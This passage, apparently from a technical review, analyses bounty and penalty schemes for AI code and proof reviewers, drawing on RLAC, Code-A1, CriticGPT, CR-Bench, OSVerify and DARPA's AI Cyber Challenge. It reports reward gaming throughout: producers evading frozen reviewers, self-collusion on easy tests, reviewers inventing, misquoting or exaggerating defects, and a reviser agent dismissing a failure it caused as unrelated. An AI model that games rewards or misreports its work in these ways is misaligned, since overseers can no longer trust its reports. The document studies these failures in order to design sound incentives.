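In the other, the reviewer stayed frozen while the producer trained. FactScore reached 0.825, compared with 0.817 with a trained reviewer. Wu and colleagues argue that this score makes the frozen reviewer look better than it was, because the producer avoided errors by writing fewer facts. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 wrong ones, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 under the trained reviewer. Which reviewer is better depends on how the payer weighs one more error against about four more correct facts.

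The producer soon learned to avoid whatever the frozen reviewer looked for, and about 81% of the claims that reviewer flagged were true. The trained reviewer kept up better, but by the sixteenth round about 60% of the claims it flagged were also true. That error rate is tolerable when the judge is a program that needs little compute and the reviewer isn't penalized for rejected reports, but much less so if a person has to examine each report.

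In a second experiment, the producer wrote programs, and the reviewer supplied only an input that it expected to break the program. The judge ran that input through both the program and a reference solution and compared the outputs. Training on 2,000 problems raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that ran the training set's existing tests on every program reached 55.9 and used 7.86 million test runs, compared with 192,000 for RLAC.

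Again, freezing the reviewer made it easier to evade. The share of the frozen reviewer's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained reviewer's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the finished programs was small. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the producer scored 93.3% with the trained reviewer and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of about two problems.

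### Code-A1: paying for tests that fail

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that the programs fail. Both started as copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder model.

For each problem, the producer writes eight programs. The reviewer sees the problem and one of the programs, and writes several sets of tests for that program. Each test consists of an input and its expected output. The judge runs the input through a reference solution. A test is valid if it runs, does not repeat another test in the set, and states the correct output. If only the stated output is wrong, the judge corrects it and still uses the test on the program, but the reviewer gets no credit for validity.

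The reviewer's reward for a set of tests is

R = α × V + (1 − α) × A,

where V is the share of valid tests, A measures how hard the tests are for the program, and α is the weight on validity, normally 0.5. The first time a problem comes up, A is simply the share of tests that the program fails. Later, the judge also runs tests that earlier programs failed, which the system stores in what the researchers call a Mistake Book. A then becomes (H − N + 1)/2, where H is the share of stored tests that the program passes and N is the share of new tests that it passes. The reviewer thus scores higher when its new tests are harder than the old ones. The producer earns N at first and the average of H and N later.

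Suppose on a first visit the reviewer writes five tests, four valid and one with a wrong predicted output, and the program fails two. The reviewer earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the producer also earns 0.6. One more failed test would add 0.1 to the reviewer's reward, and one more wrong prediction would subtract 0.1. The weight on validity therefore works like a report charge. It also gives the reviewer 0.5 for five valid tests that find no defects, while a pure bounty would give it nothing.

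Each set contains exactly five tests. If the reviewer could choose the number, it could submit one safe test, or submit many to raise the chance that some succeed.

The researchers varied the weight α on the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They scored the test writer by multiplying the share of its tests that were correct by the share of faults the tests caught. The faults were small errors that the benchmark had inserted into working programs. The untrained model scored 3.63. With α at 0.5, the score rose to 7.14. With no weight on validity, it rose only to 3.94, because the model hit on difficult tests by chance and did not learn to write sound ones. With all the weight on validity, the model settled on trivial tests from which the producer learned little.

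Two related methods also reward tests that expose faults. UTRL, from *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025), trains a test writer and a code writer in turn. *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the test writer and rewards a failure only if the predicted output is right. When any input that could expose a fault was rewarded, the accuracy of predicted outputs fell from 68% to 45%, and the share of usable fault-finding tests stayed near 30%.

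In an example from Wang and colleagues, the producer had to write a program that finds every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without repeating a set. Its program passed all the human-written tests but could return the same set twice. The trained reviewer exposed the fault by writing tests full of repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0.

The next table gives the average share of correct programs on three programming benchmarks. In the self-play column, one model wrote both the programs and the tests, but could not see the programs while writing the tests.

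| Parameters | Untrained | Human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but it beat human-written tests by at most about one point. It is useful in practice because it can replace those tests if a reference solution exists.

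### Self-collusion when one model plays both roles

Wang and colleagues use two models because they expect a single one to cheat. They argue that a model that sees its own program while writing the tests will write trivial ones, because it gains more from passing than it loses for weak testing. They call this self-collusion. Hiding the program while the model writes the tests can prevent this, but the tests then cannot target that program's particular faults. Using two models with opposed rewards is meant to make it safe to show the reviewer the code.

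Under the reward formula, five valid tests on a first visit earn the producer 1 and the reviewer 0.5 if the program passes them, for a total of 1.5, but 0 and 1 if it fails them, for a total of 1. A single model that collected both rewards would therefore do better with easy tests. Under a strict zero-sum rule, the totals would be equal and this incentive would disappear. Two separate models that managed to coordinate would also gain from easy tests, because their combined rewards would be the same as the single model's.

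It is less clear whether training would teach the model to write easy tests for its own programs. The training method compares each set of tests with other sets of tests, and each program with other programs, so an easy set would still score below a hard one even if the same model had written the program. Collusion would arise only if training pooled the two rewards, or if a habit learned in one role carried over to the other through the shared weights.

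The experiments leave open whether separating the models is what makes it safe to show the reviewer the code, because the researchers never trained a single model that could see its own programs while writing tests. They did train two separate models with the programs hidden from the reviewer. At 1.5 billion parameters, that pair scored 55.00, below both the full Code-A1 system at 56.95 and the single self-play model at 55.88. Showing the reviewer the code clearly helped, but separating the models brought no benefit by itself.

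At every model size, Code-A1's reviewer wrote correct tests more often than the self-play model did, but with five tests per problem, the self-play model's tests caught slightly more of the inserted faults. At 7 billion parameters, 37% of Code-A1's tests were correct and they caught 53% of the faults, compared with 35% and 56% for self-play.

A model can also write weak tests without any incentive to do so. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models caught 14% of the faults in code when they wrote tests after it, compared with 25% for tests written independently, because the later tests copied the code's mistakes. A model may misunderstand a problem in both roles, and two copies of the same model may share the misunderstanding. Seeing the program still helped in Code-A1, so a reward for making the program fail may partly counteract the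 tendency to copy its mistakes.

### What the judge needs

All of these schemes rely on a source of truth outside the two models.

| Scheme | What decides who is right |
|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | The correct answer to each yes-or-no question |
| Kirchner and colleagues; Kim and Lee | The known final answer to each maths problem |
| RLAC, biographies | An automated fact-checker using Wikipedia |
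| RLAC, programs | Reference solutions that a model wrote and existing tests vetted |
| Code-A1 | A reference solution for every problem |

The known answers in the maths experiments are a weak standard for reviewing. They show only whether the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches it through a faulty step counts as correct.

Methods presented as less dependent on references often still rely on them to some extent. According to the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), UTRL still uses reference programs, while CURE, a self-play method from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), does without them but uses trusted tests to label the programs it generates.

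A reviewer is useful even to a payer that already has a reference solution. The reference solution gives the right output for a given input, but it can't be used on its own to tell which of the many possible inputs will break a particular program. The reviewer learns to search for those inputs.

The larger difficulty comes after training, when the models work on problems without a reference solution. Even at 7 billion parameters, nearly two thirds of the Code-A1 reviewer's tests were incorrect, and a test with the wrong expected output fails a correct program.

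Wang and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter reviewer without a reference solution. The producer wrote 16 programs per problem, the reviewer wrote tests from the problem description alone, and the program that passed the most tests became the answer. This raised the producer's score from 66.15 to 67.81. An untrained reviewer raised it to 67.45, so training the reviewer added only about a third of a point.

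## Reviewers that report defects that are not there

A reviewer often ends a check with a suspicion and no proof. For example, a line of code looks wrong, but the reviewer has not found an input that makes it fail. Reporting the suspicion earns money on average only if the chance of a defect is above the break-even probability from the inspection game, (f + c)/(b + f).

Suppose the bounty is 10 units, and following up a suspicion and filing the report costs the reviewer 1 unit. If rejected reports carry no penalty, the reviewer gains on average by reporting any defect it is more than 10% confident is real. A penalty of 2 units per rejected report raises that threshold to 25%, and a penalty of 10 units raises it to 55%.

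When rejected reports carry no penalty, the reviewer gains, without having to lie, by filing findings that are probably wrong. A finding with a 15% chance of being real earns 1.5 units on average and costs 1 unit to file, so the reviewer profits even though 17 of every 20 such reports waste the judge's time.

### When the judge accepts false reports

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Now suppose it accepts a false report with probability e, and still accepts every true one. A reviewer that makes up a defect gains b with probability e and loses f otherwise, so invention pays when

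eb − (1 − e)f − c > 0, which gives e > (f + c)/(b + f).

The threshold is the same as before, because the reviewer's reward depends only on the chance that the judge accepts the report. The reviewer earns as much for a false defect that the judge mistakenly accepts as for a real one.

Judge errors also make doubtful findings more attractive to report. If the reviewer has confidence p in a finding, the judge accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)e. The table shows how confident the reviewer must be for a report to pay when b = 10 and c = 1.

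| Report charge | Judge never accepts false reports | Accepts 5% | Accepts 20% | Accepts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | 10% | 5% | Invention pays | Invention pays |
| f = 2 | 25% | 21% | 6% | Invention pays |
| f = 10 | 55% | 53% | 44% | 36% |

The table's assumption that inventing a defect takes as much effort as looking for one favors the payer, because a model can write a plausible complaint without reading the work. If inventing a defect takes no effort, the charge has to exceed eb/(1 − e) to deter it. That is about 0.5 for a judge that accepts 5% of false reports, 2.5 for one that accepts 20%, and 10 for one that accepts half.

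The judge's error rate can also rise during training. Each false report that the judge accepts makes similar reports more likely, so the reviewer gradually learns to write the kinds of false reports that the judge misses. A judge that accepts 5% of false reports at the start may accept a much larger share of later ones.

### Inventions, trifles, exaggerations and misquotations

Spurious reports differ in what a judge would have to check to stop them.

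*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) measured how often a critic model objected to a correct answer. The rate was 0.8–1.7% on the test set ARC and 3.0–10.7% on Code Contests, a set of programming problems. The critics more often made the opposite error, endorsing a wrong answer in 7–20% of cases.

A judge that checks only the reviewer's verdict cannot detect invented defects. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a reviewer to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score came to a human expert's. The reviewer could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if the problems it listed did not exist. The researchers added a second model that checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the reviewer's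 reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the reviewer was trained to raise this same rating, so part of the gain may reflect learning what the second model accepts.

A trivial defect is real but not worth anyone's attention. A judge that tests only whether a report is true will accept all reports of trivial defects, so no charge on reports will deter them. Reviewers may also report trivial defects before they learn to find more important ones. Early in one *RLAC* run, the reviewer's proposed errors were often minor or wrong, and the producer's factual accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before it began to rise.

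Reviewers can gain by exaggerating a bug's severity when the bounty depends on severity. The *bug hunt* instructions offer 1 point for a low-severity bug and 10 for a critical one, so labelling a low-severity bug as critical can earn ten times as much. If the judge corrects the label and awards the lower amount, the reviewer loses nothing by trying. If the judge instead throws out the whole report, exaggerating still earns more on average than labelling the bug correctly, provided the judge misses the exaggeration more than one time in ten.

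The reviewer can also attack a claim that the work never made. Suppose a biography correctly gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw, and the reviewer reports the claim "Marie Curie was born in Paris". A fact-checker that looks only at the claim finds it false and pays the bounty. *RLAC* calls this information injection and guards against it by having the judge first confirm that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the reviewer named.

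*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) keeps this check while adapting the method to questions about people's behaviour, such as whether a speaker in a video clip is joking. The reviewer copies the exact words it objects to and restates them as a claim of at most 20 words. A fixed model, which is given only those two pieces of text, checks whether the claim is a quotation or direct paraphrase. A judge compares the claim with the clip only after this check. The researchers note that without it, the reviewer could earn rewards for claims the answer never contained.

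The adapted method did better than the untrained model on three of four tests and worse on the fourth, humour recognition. Those results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the check contributed. But the check is easy to run, and it prevents misquotation without discouraging honest reports.

### Finding more and inventing more

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured the link between how thorough a reviewer is and how often it invents defects, using CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each caught the inserted bug, covered the serious problems, and contained invented bugs or nitpicks. They also gave each critique an overall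 rating. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code themselves, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. On bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, and contractors working with CriticGPT did it less than CriticGPT alone.

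Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining. For each piece of code, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and scored each one by adding its predicted rating to an adjustable bonus for every passage it highlighted. The procedure then picked the critique with the highest score. The bonus worked like a bounty on every report, true or false. As the researchers raised it, the critiques became more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims.

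McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models. The code samples were short, and the inserted bugs differed from those models make on their own. CriticGPT is several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current reviewers.

The same pattern appears with newer models on larger projects. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected pull requests that had introduced a known bug into established open-source software, and checked 174 of them by hand. It tested two models, each in two setups. In one, the model reviewed the change in a single pass, and in the other, it was instructed to go back over its review and look for bugs it had missed. Another model classified each comment as identifying the known bug, making some other valid suggestion, or being noise, meaning wrong, irrelevant or insignificant.

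| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments that were noise | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 16% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, told to look again | 32.8% | 34% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 26% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to look again | 27.6% | 52% | 0.91 |

The published rates also imply that, when it looked again, GPT-5.2 found about 10 more known bugs and made about 160 more noise comments, or 16 noise comments for each extra bug. GPT-5-mini found about 16 more bugs and made about 550 more noise comments, or roughly 35 per extra bug.

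Precision in this benchmark was only 3–5%, but that figure is a poor guide to false alarms because each pull request has one known bug and every other comment counts as a false positive, even a valid suggestion. The share of comments classed as noise is more informative, although it depends on the judgement of the model that sorted them.

Neither CriticGPT nor the *CR-Bench* reviewers earned a bounty per defect. A bounty with no penalty for each report would encourage extra reports, as the instruction to look again did, and training would keep reinforcing this for as long as extra reports increased the reward.

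### What a finding is worth to the payer

The right amount of noise depends on what a real defect costs and on who deals with the false alarms. Both enter the formula by which Trębacz and colleagues value the findings of OpenAI's Codex reviewer. With P for the chance that a finding is correct, S for the cost it saves, V for human verification and A for the damage from a false alarm, the finding is worth

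P × S − V − (1 − P) × A,

which is positive when P is above (V + A)/(S + A). This has the same form as the reviewer's break-even probability. The saving takes the place of the bounty, verification takes the place of the review cost, and the damage from a false alarm takes the place of the report charge.

Suppose checking a report costs 5 units and a false alarm does another 5 units of damage. A defect that would cost 40 units is then worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 22% confident that it is real, and one that would cost 400 is worth reporting above 2.5%. A defect that would cost only 4 is never worth reporting, even when the reviewer is certain, because checking the report costs more than the defect. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

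A bounty of 10 with a report charge of 2 sets the reviewer's threshold at 25%, which is close to the right level for the 40-unit defect but far too high for the 400-unit one. The payer can correct this by paying more for severe defects, but this gives the reviewer a reason to exaggerate severity.

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in the reviewer it released because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Users can still instruct it to report anything from only the most critical problems to as many findings as possible.

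Better tools can also reduce false alarms. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the whole codebase and let it run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Payment rules influence which suspicions a reviewer reports, but a reviewer that can run tests can find out whether a suspicion is correct.

The priorities reverse when a reviewer's findings serve as a training signal. For this use, Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible and accept over-sensitive checkers. No person has to read each false alarm, so V is small. The checker can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what a developer intended. When training compares several attempts at the same task, a false alarm that affects all of them equally doesn't change the comparison.

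False alarms do more damage when they follow a pattern. If a checker objects to an unusual but correct style, the producer learns to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a producer trained too hard against such a checker may become overly cautious or stylised. This is one reason they train the released reviewer separately.

### When another agent acts on the comments

Authors change their code after about half of the Codex reviewer's comments, but a change does not prove that the original code was wrong. If an agent responding to comments changes code too readily, even a reasonable comment can do harm.

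*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment with three agents. The first wrote a fix for a software problem, the second reviewed it, and the third revised the code using the review. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real projects, and hidden tests scored the code before and after the revision. The average score did not change significantly, and more than 70% of individual trials ended with the same score. The review helped in some cases. For example, one patch went from passing 22 of 23 tests to passing all of them, whichever model and review format the engineers used.

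To check whether review could do harm, the engineers sent the reviewer 15 patches that already passed every test. It commented on 8 of them. Six of the comments asked for more tests, and the other two raised possible errors in the code. After the revisions, one of the 15 patches was worse. The experiment shows that this can happen, but 15 patches are too few to give more than a rough idea of how often.

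In another example, a strong model had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour values, and the reviewer asked for tests of percentages and boundary values. A weaker model added the tests but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and the weaker model dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes. The reviewer's request was reasonable, so a judge would have had no reason to reject it.

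Longer comments made this overreach worse. The engineers compared full comments of more than 6,000 characters with summaries of under 1,000 across 64 trials on 16 tasks.

| Agent revising the code | Form of comment | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

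On one task, Sonnet changed four lines after reading the summary, and the score stayed at 16 of 17 tests. After reading the full comments on the same patch, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the score fell to 8.

The engineers fixed this by changing the reviser's instructions, which had originally told it to fix the issues in the review. When they let it skip fixes it was not confident about, Sonnet's worst failures disappeared, while Opus behaved much as before. In OpenAI's formula, this change lowers A, the damage from a false alarm, without asking the reviewer to report less. It also protects against true but trivial comments, which a report charge does not.

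### What a report charge silences

The main remedy for spurious reports is to charge reviewers more for each rejected report. Reviewers then withhold some findings, and the harm depends on how many of those are real defects.

Suppose a reviewer has 100 suspicions. It is 90% confident in 20 of them, 40% confident in another 40, and 15% confident in the remaining 40. If its confidence is accurate, 40 of the 100 are real defects. The table is based on an error-free judge and the earlier costs, which were 5 units for verification and 5 for a false alarm. It leaves out the bounties.

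| Report charge | Real defects reported | False reports | Value to payer if a defect costs 40 | Value to payer if a defect costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | 40 | 60 | 800 | 15,200 |
| f = 2 | 34 | 26 | 930 | 13,170 |
| f = 10 | 18 | 2 | 610 | 7,090 |

A charge of 2 removes more than half of the false reports but also loses 6 of the 40 real defects, which is worthwhile when a defect costs 40 but not when it costs 400. A charge of 10 removes nearly all the false reports but loses 22 real defects, which does more harm than good at either cost.

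In *CR-Bench*, each extra bug that GPT-5.2 found by looking again came with about 16 noise comments. If each noise comment costs the payer 10 units in verification and damage, the second look is worthwhile only for bugs that would each cost the payer more than about 165 units. With a bounty of 10 per bug and a charge of 2 per noise comment, the reviewer would gain about 100 units from the extra bugs and lose about 320 on the noise, so it would stop after the first pass. That would suit a payer worried about ordinary bugs, but not one looking for a rare security hole.

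A high charge does even more harm when the judge also rejects true reports. If the judge wrongly rejects three in ten of them, a finding in which the reviewer is 75% confident has only a 52.5% chance of acceptance, and at a charge of 10 the reviewer does better not to report it. In the extreme case, a reviewer almost stops reporting, as the one trained by Agarwal and colleagues did under the default rewards.

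Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested the opposite penalty. They trained a reviewer called Arbiter to accept or reject programs, and compared a version with no extra penalty to one that lost 0.5 for accepting a faulty program. On the harder test programs, the rates they report imply that the penalty cut wrong acceptances from 46 to 31 but raised wrong rejections of sound programs from 49 to 78. The researchers left the penalty out of the final version. In this experiment, penalizing one kind of error shifted a trained reviewer towards the other, though the researchers did not test a report charge.

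Arbiter's main reward discourages unsupported rejections in a different way. In an early run, the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. The reviewer almost stopped running tests because guessing that a program was faulty was usually right, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed at 56–58%. The researchers then made the reward for a correct rejection depend mostly on evidence. Rejecting a faulty program without evidence earned 0.05. Supplying a legal test input added 0.15, an input that actually broke the program added another 0.75, and naming the right type of failure added the last 0.05.

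With this reward, the share of faulty programs for which the reviewer found a breaking input rose from 41% before training to 63% after it. A weak suspicion now earns little without a test, but the reviewer loses nothing by investigating it, so it tests doubtful findings instead of staying silent about them. The reward still leaves a gap for acceptances. No single test can prove a program correct, so a correct acceptance earns the full 1.00 without any evidence. On the training programs, a reviewer that accepted everything unread would average 0.15, against about 0.04 for one that rejected everything without a test.

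A payer can also filter reports before anyone acts on them. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a code reviewer with a separate step that removes only comments contradicted by the code change. It keeps comments that the change neither supports nor contradicts, since the evidence for them may be elsewhere in the project. Against 1,505 reference comments, the system reached 25–38% precision and 12–20% recall, depending on the underlying model. Two set-ups of the coding agent Claude Code had higher recall, at 23–29%, but only 7–8% precision. These figures compare whole systems, so the filter may not account for all of the difference. Unlike a charge per report, the filter removes a false comment without making the reviewer less likely to raise others.

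## Who decides that a defect is real, and how missed ones come to light

A reviewer working for a bounty earns money for whatever the judge accepts, so the judge's standard of proof determines which defects are worth looking for. Most schemes use one of four kinds of judge.

| Judge | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails | Real defects that earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test run against a reference solution | The program, a test input and a trusted solution | Whether the two outputs differ | The trusted solution is wrong, or several outputs are acceptable | Slow, insecure or badly organised code that gives the right output |
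| Working demonstration | The program and an input meant to break it | Whether the program crashes | The crash depends on settings or on repeated runs | Flaws that cause no crash, or that nobody can yet trigger |
| Trained model | The work and a written report | A verdict, often with a probability | False reports can be persuasive, and some errors are unfamiliar | Defects the model cannot follow or classes as minor |
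| Human expert | The work and a written report | A verdict with reasons | Experts overlook things and have little time | Subtle defects in work that looks convincing |

Tests can miss many defects. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had two coding agents repair known security flaws. Each patch had to build, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. Two people then read the patches that passed and found faults in 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent specialised in security repairs. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A judge that relied on the same tests would have rejected a correct report of that fault.

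Researchers usually measure the other judges against human experts, but experts make mistakes too. In Hard2Verify, a collection of AI-written maths solutions, experts with PhD-level training marked each solution step by step and judged 42 to be fully valid. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined the collection and found that five of the 42 were invalid, and another expert confirmed this. One of the five claimed that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. One wide rectangle above two squares is a counterexample. A reviewer that had reported this error to the original experts might well have lost the report charge. Experts are also slow, and too many reports can overwhelm them, as happened in software bug bounties.

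The judge's errors also weaken the producer's reason to be careful. In the inspection game, carelessness gained the producer 2 units and an accepted report cost it 4, so checking half of the work was enough to deter it. Agarwal and colleagues extend the game to a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge accepts a true report with probability t and a false one with probability e, the checking rate needed to deter carelessness rises from G/L to

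G / (L × (t − e)).

With t at 90% and e at 10%, the reviewer has to check 62.5% of the work. With t at 70% and e at 30%, the formula gives 125%, so the producer does best to be careless even if the reviewer checks everything. A careful producer would still pay the charge too often for being careful to be worthwhile.

### Scoring in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a large trial of paying for working demonstrations. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), seven teams entered AI systems that searched real open-source software for security flaws. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in the software, most of them written by hand and inspired by past flaws.

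The main evidence was a "proof of vulnerability", an input that reproducibly crashes the program. Under the scoring guide AIxCC (2025) issued to teams, a proof earned up to 2 points, a working patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on another tool's alert up to 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Teams could also link a proof to its patch or to an alert, which earned them up to 7 more points if every link was right but lost them points if any was wrong.

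The guide then multiplies a team's points in each challenge by an accuracy multiplier,

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate. A proof that did not reproduce the crash counted as inaccurate. A second proof of the same flaw counted neither way, because extra proofs help to test patches.

If half of a team's submissions are wrong, r is 0.5 and (1 − r)⁴ is 0.0625. The multiplier is then 0.9375, so the team loses 6.25% of its points.

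| Accurate submissions | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 6.25% |
| 40% | 0.8704 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.684 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.344 | 66% |

The multiplier works like a report charge that depends on the team's record in that challenge. Suppose a team has ten correct proofs worth 2 points each. Its first wrong submission lowers its score by about 0.001 points. After ten wrong submissions, the next one lowers it by about 0.26 points, and after thirty, by about 0.21, because each further error changes the ratio less. With no errors, the team gains on average from submitting a proof with almost any chance of being right. With ten errors, it needs a chance of about 11%. The running example, with its report charge of 2 units, required 25%.

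The charge is mild by design. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to discourage spam while leaving room for experiments.

Deductions for inaccuracy moved the security firm Theori from second place to third in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Before the deductions, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220. Theori lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits 0.6. Second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

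Requiring a demonstration also caused systems to miss real flaws. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but systems that ran each proof only once discarded valid ones. Another flaw, an integer overflow, showed up only under a particular error-detection tool, and only one team handled it.

Failing to demonstrate a flaw does not prove that code is sound, as the contest's alerts showed. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, 8 about real flaws and 5 false. Three teams mainly confirmed an alert when they had a matching proof, and had no way to declare an alert false. They answered 8, 7 and 1 of the alerts, and the team that answered 8 confirmed two false ones. Two other teams relied mainly on a language model's judgement and could also call alerts false. They got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

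### A model trained to reject invented and minor errors

Many kinds of work have no equivalent of a software crash to show that a defect is real. A mathematical proof written in ordinary language can fail at a single step, and someone has to judge whether that step matters. Nie and colleagues at Stanford built a system for this, OSVerify, which is meant to discard as many invalid solutions as possible before human experts read the rest, while discarding very few valid ones.

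One model looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and quarter separately, with the full text still in view. A second model, the validator, judges each proposed error separately, 16 times, as not real, minor or substantial. The system discards a solution if the share of "substantial" verdicts for any one error reaches a set threshold.

The proposer can suggest doubtful errors freely because the validator filters them. The validator's instructions treat wrongly rejecting a solution as worse than missing an error. If a payer used the validator to judge bounty claims, reviewers would earn nothing for real but minor errors, or for serious ones it could not confirm.

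The researchers trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors. Of these, 903 came from valid solutions, so the correct verdict was "not real" or "minor". The other 784 came from invalid solutions. Because a flawed solution can also attract false criticism, the researchers gave the untrained validator the reference answer and kept an error only if the validator judged it substantial in at least three of five verdicts. During training, the validator did not see the reference answer and received a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and 0 otherwise.

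The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method discarded when it could wrongly discard at most 5% of valid ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that the researchers chose because it was too weak to solve many of the problems reliably. In the voting method, the model judged each whole solution 16 times.

| Test set | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify, untrained validator | OSVerify, trained validator |
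|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Compared with voting, the untrained version left experts 46% fewer invalid solutions on average, and the trained version left 57% fewer. Most of the gain came from separating the two jobs. This supports requiring bounty reviewers to name a particular defect, since a judge can check one claim more reliably than a whole piece of work.

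The test sets are small. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit on wrong rejections allows only one. The researchers also set the thresholds using the same solutions they used for scoring. When they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, the untrained version discarded 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, so the advantage did not depend on that choice.

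The researchers also ran the system with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed that it found real mistakes in all of them, though the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

Nie and colleagues trained only the validator and gave the proposer no reward. In a bounty scheme, the proposer would also be trained and could learn to exploit the validator's mistakes. A better validator also cannot recover errors that the proposer misses. Training the validator brought no gain on Hard2Verify because, even untrained, it confirmed a real error in nearly every invalid solution where the proposer had found one.

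### Random review of work without reports

Under a pay-per-report rule, a reviewer that reports nothing earns the same whether the work is sound or defective. The payer learns nothing about missed defects, however good the judge is.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that the judge examine every piece of work the reviewer flags, and each unflagged piece with probability ρ. The payer draws the unflagged pieces at random after the reviewer has decided, and neither the producer nor the reviewer knows which they are. Otherwise the reviewer could check only the pieces the judge was going to see. If the judge finds a missed defect, the payer can charge both the producer and the reviewer.

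Suppose the reviewer examines 1,000 pieces and flags 200, and the judge confirms defects in 150 of those. The payer sends the judge a random tenth of the other 800, and the judge finds defects in 8 of these 80 pieces. Since the sample is a tenth of the unflagged pieces, the reviewer probably missed about 80 defects. Its recall is then 150/(150 + 80), or 65%. A payer that forgot to scale up the 8 would calculate 150/158, or 95%.

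The estimate is rough because it rests on only 8 defects. Allowing only for sampling error, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 150, so recall could be anywhere from 50% to 81%. A larger sample narrows the range but takes more of the judge's time.

Random review also gives the reviewer a reason to check when defects are rare. If 5% of the work in the running example is defective, an accurate reviewer loses half a unit per check on average. If the judge reviews a tenth of unflagged work and the payer charges the reviewer 100 units for each missed defect the judge finds, approving a piece unread costs the reviewer the same on average (0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 units). If the defect rate halves to 2.5%, the charge must rise to 300 units to keep the two options equal.

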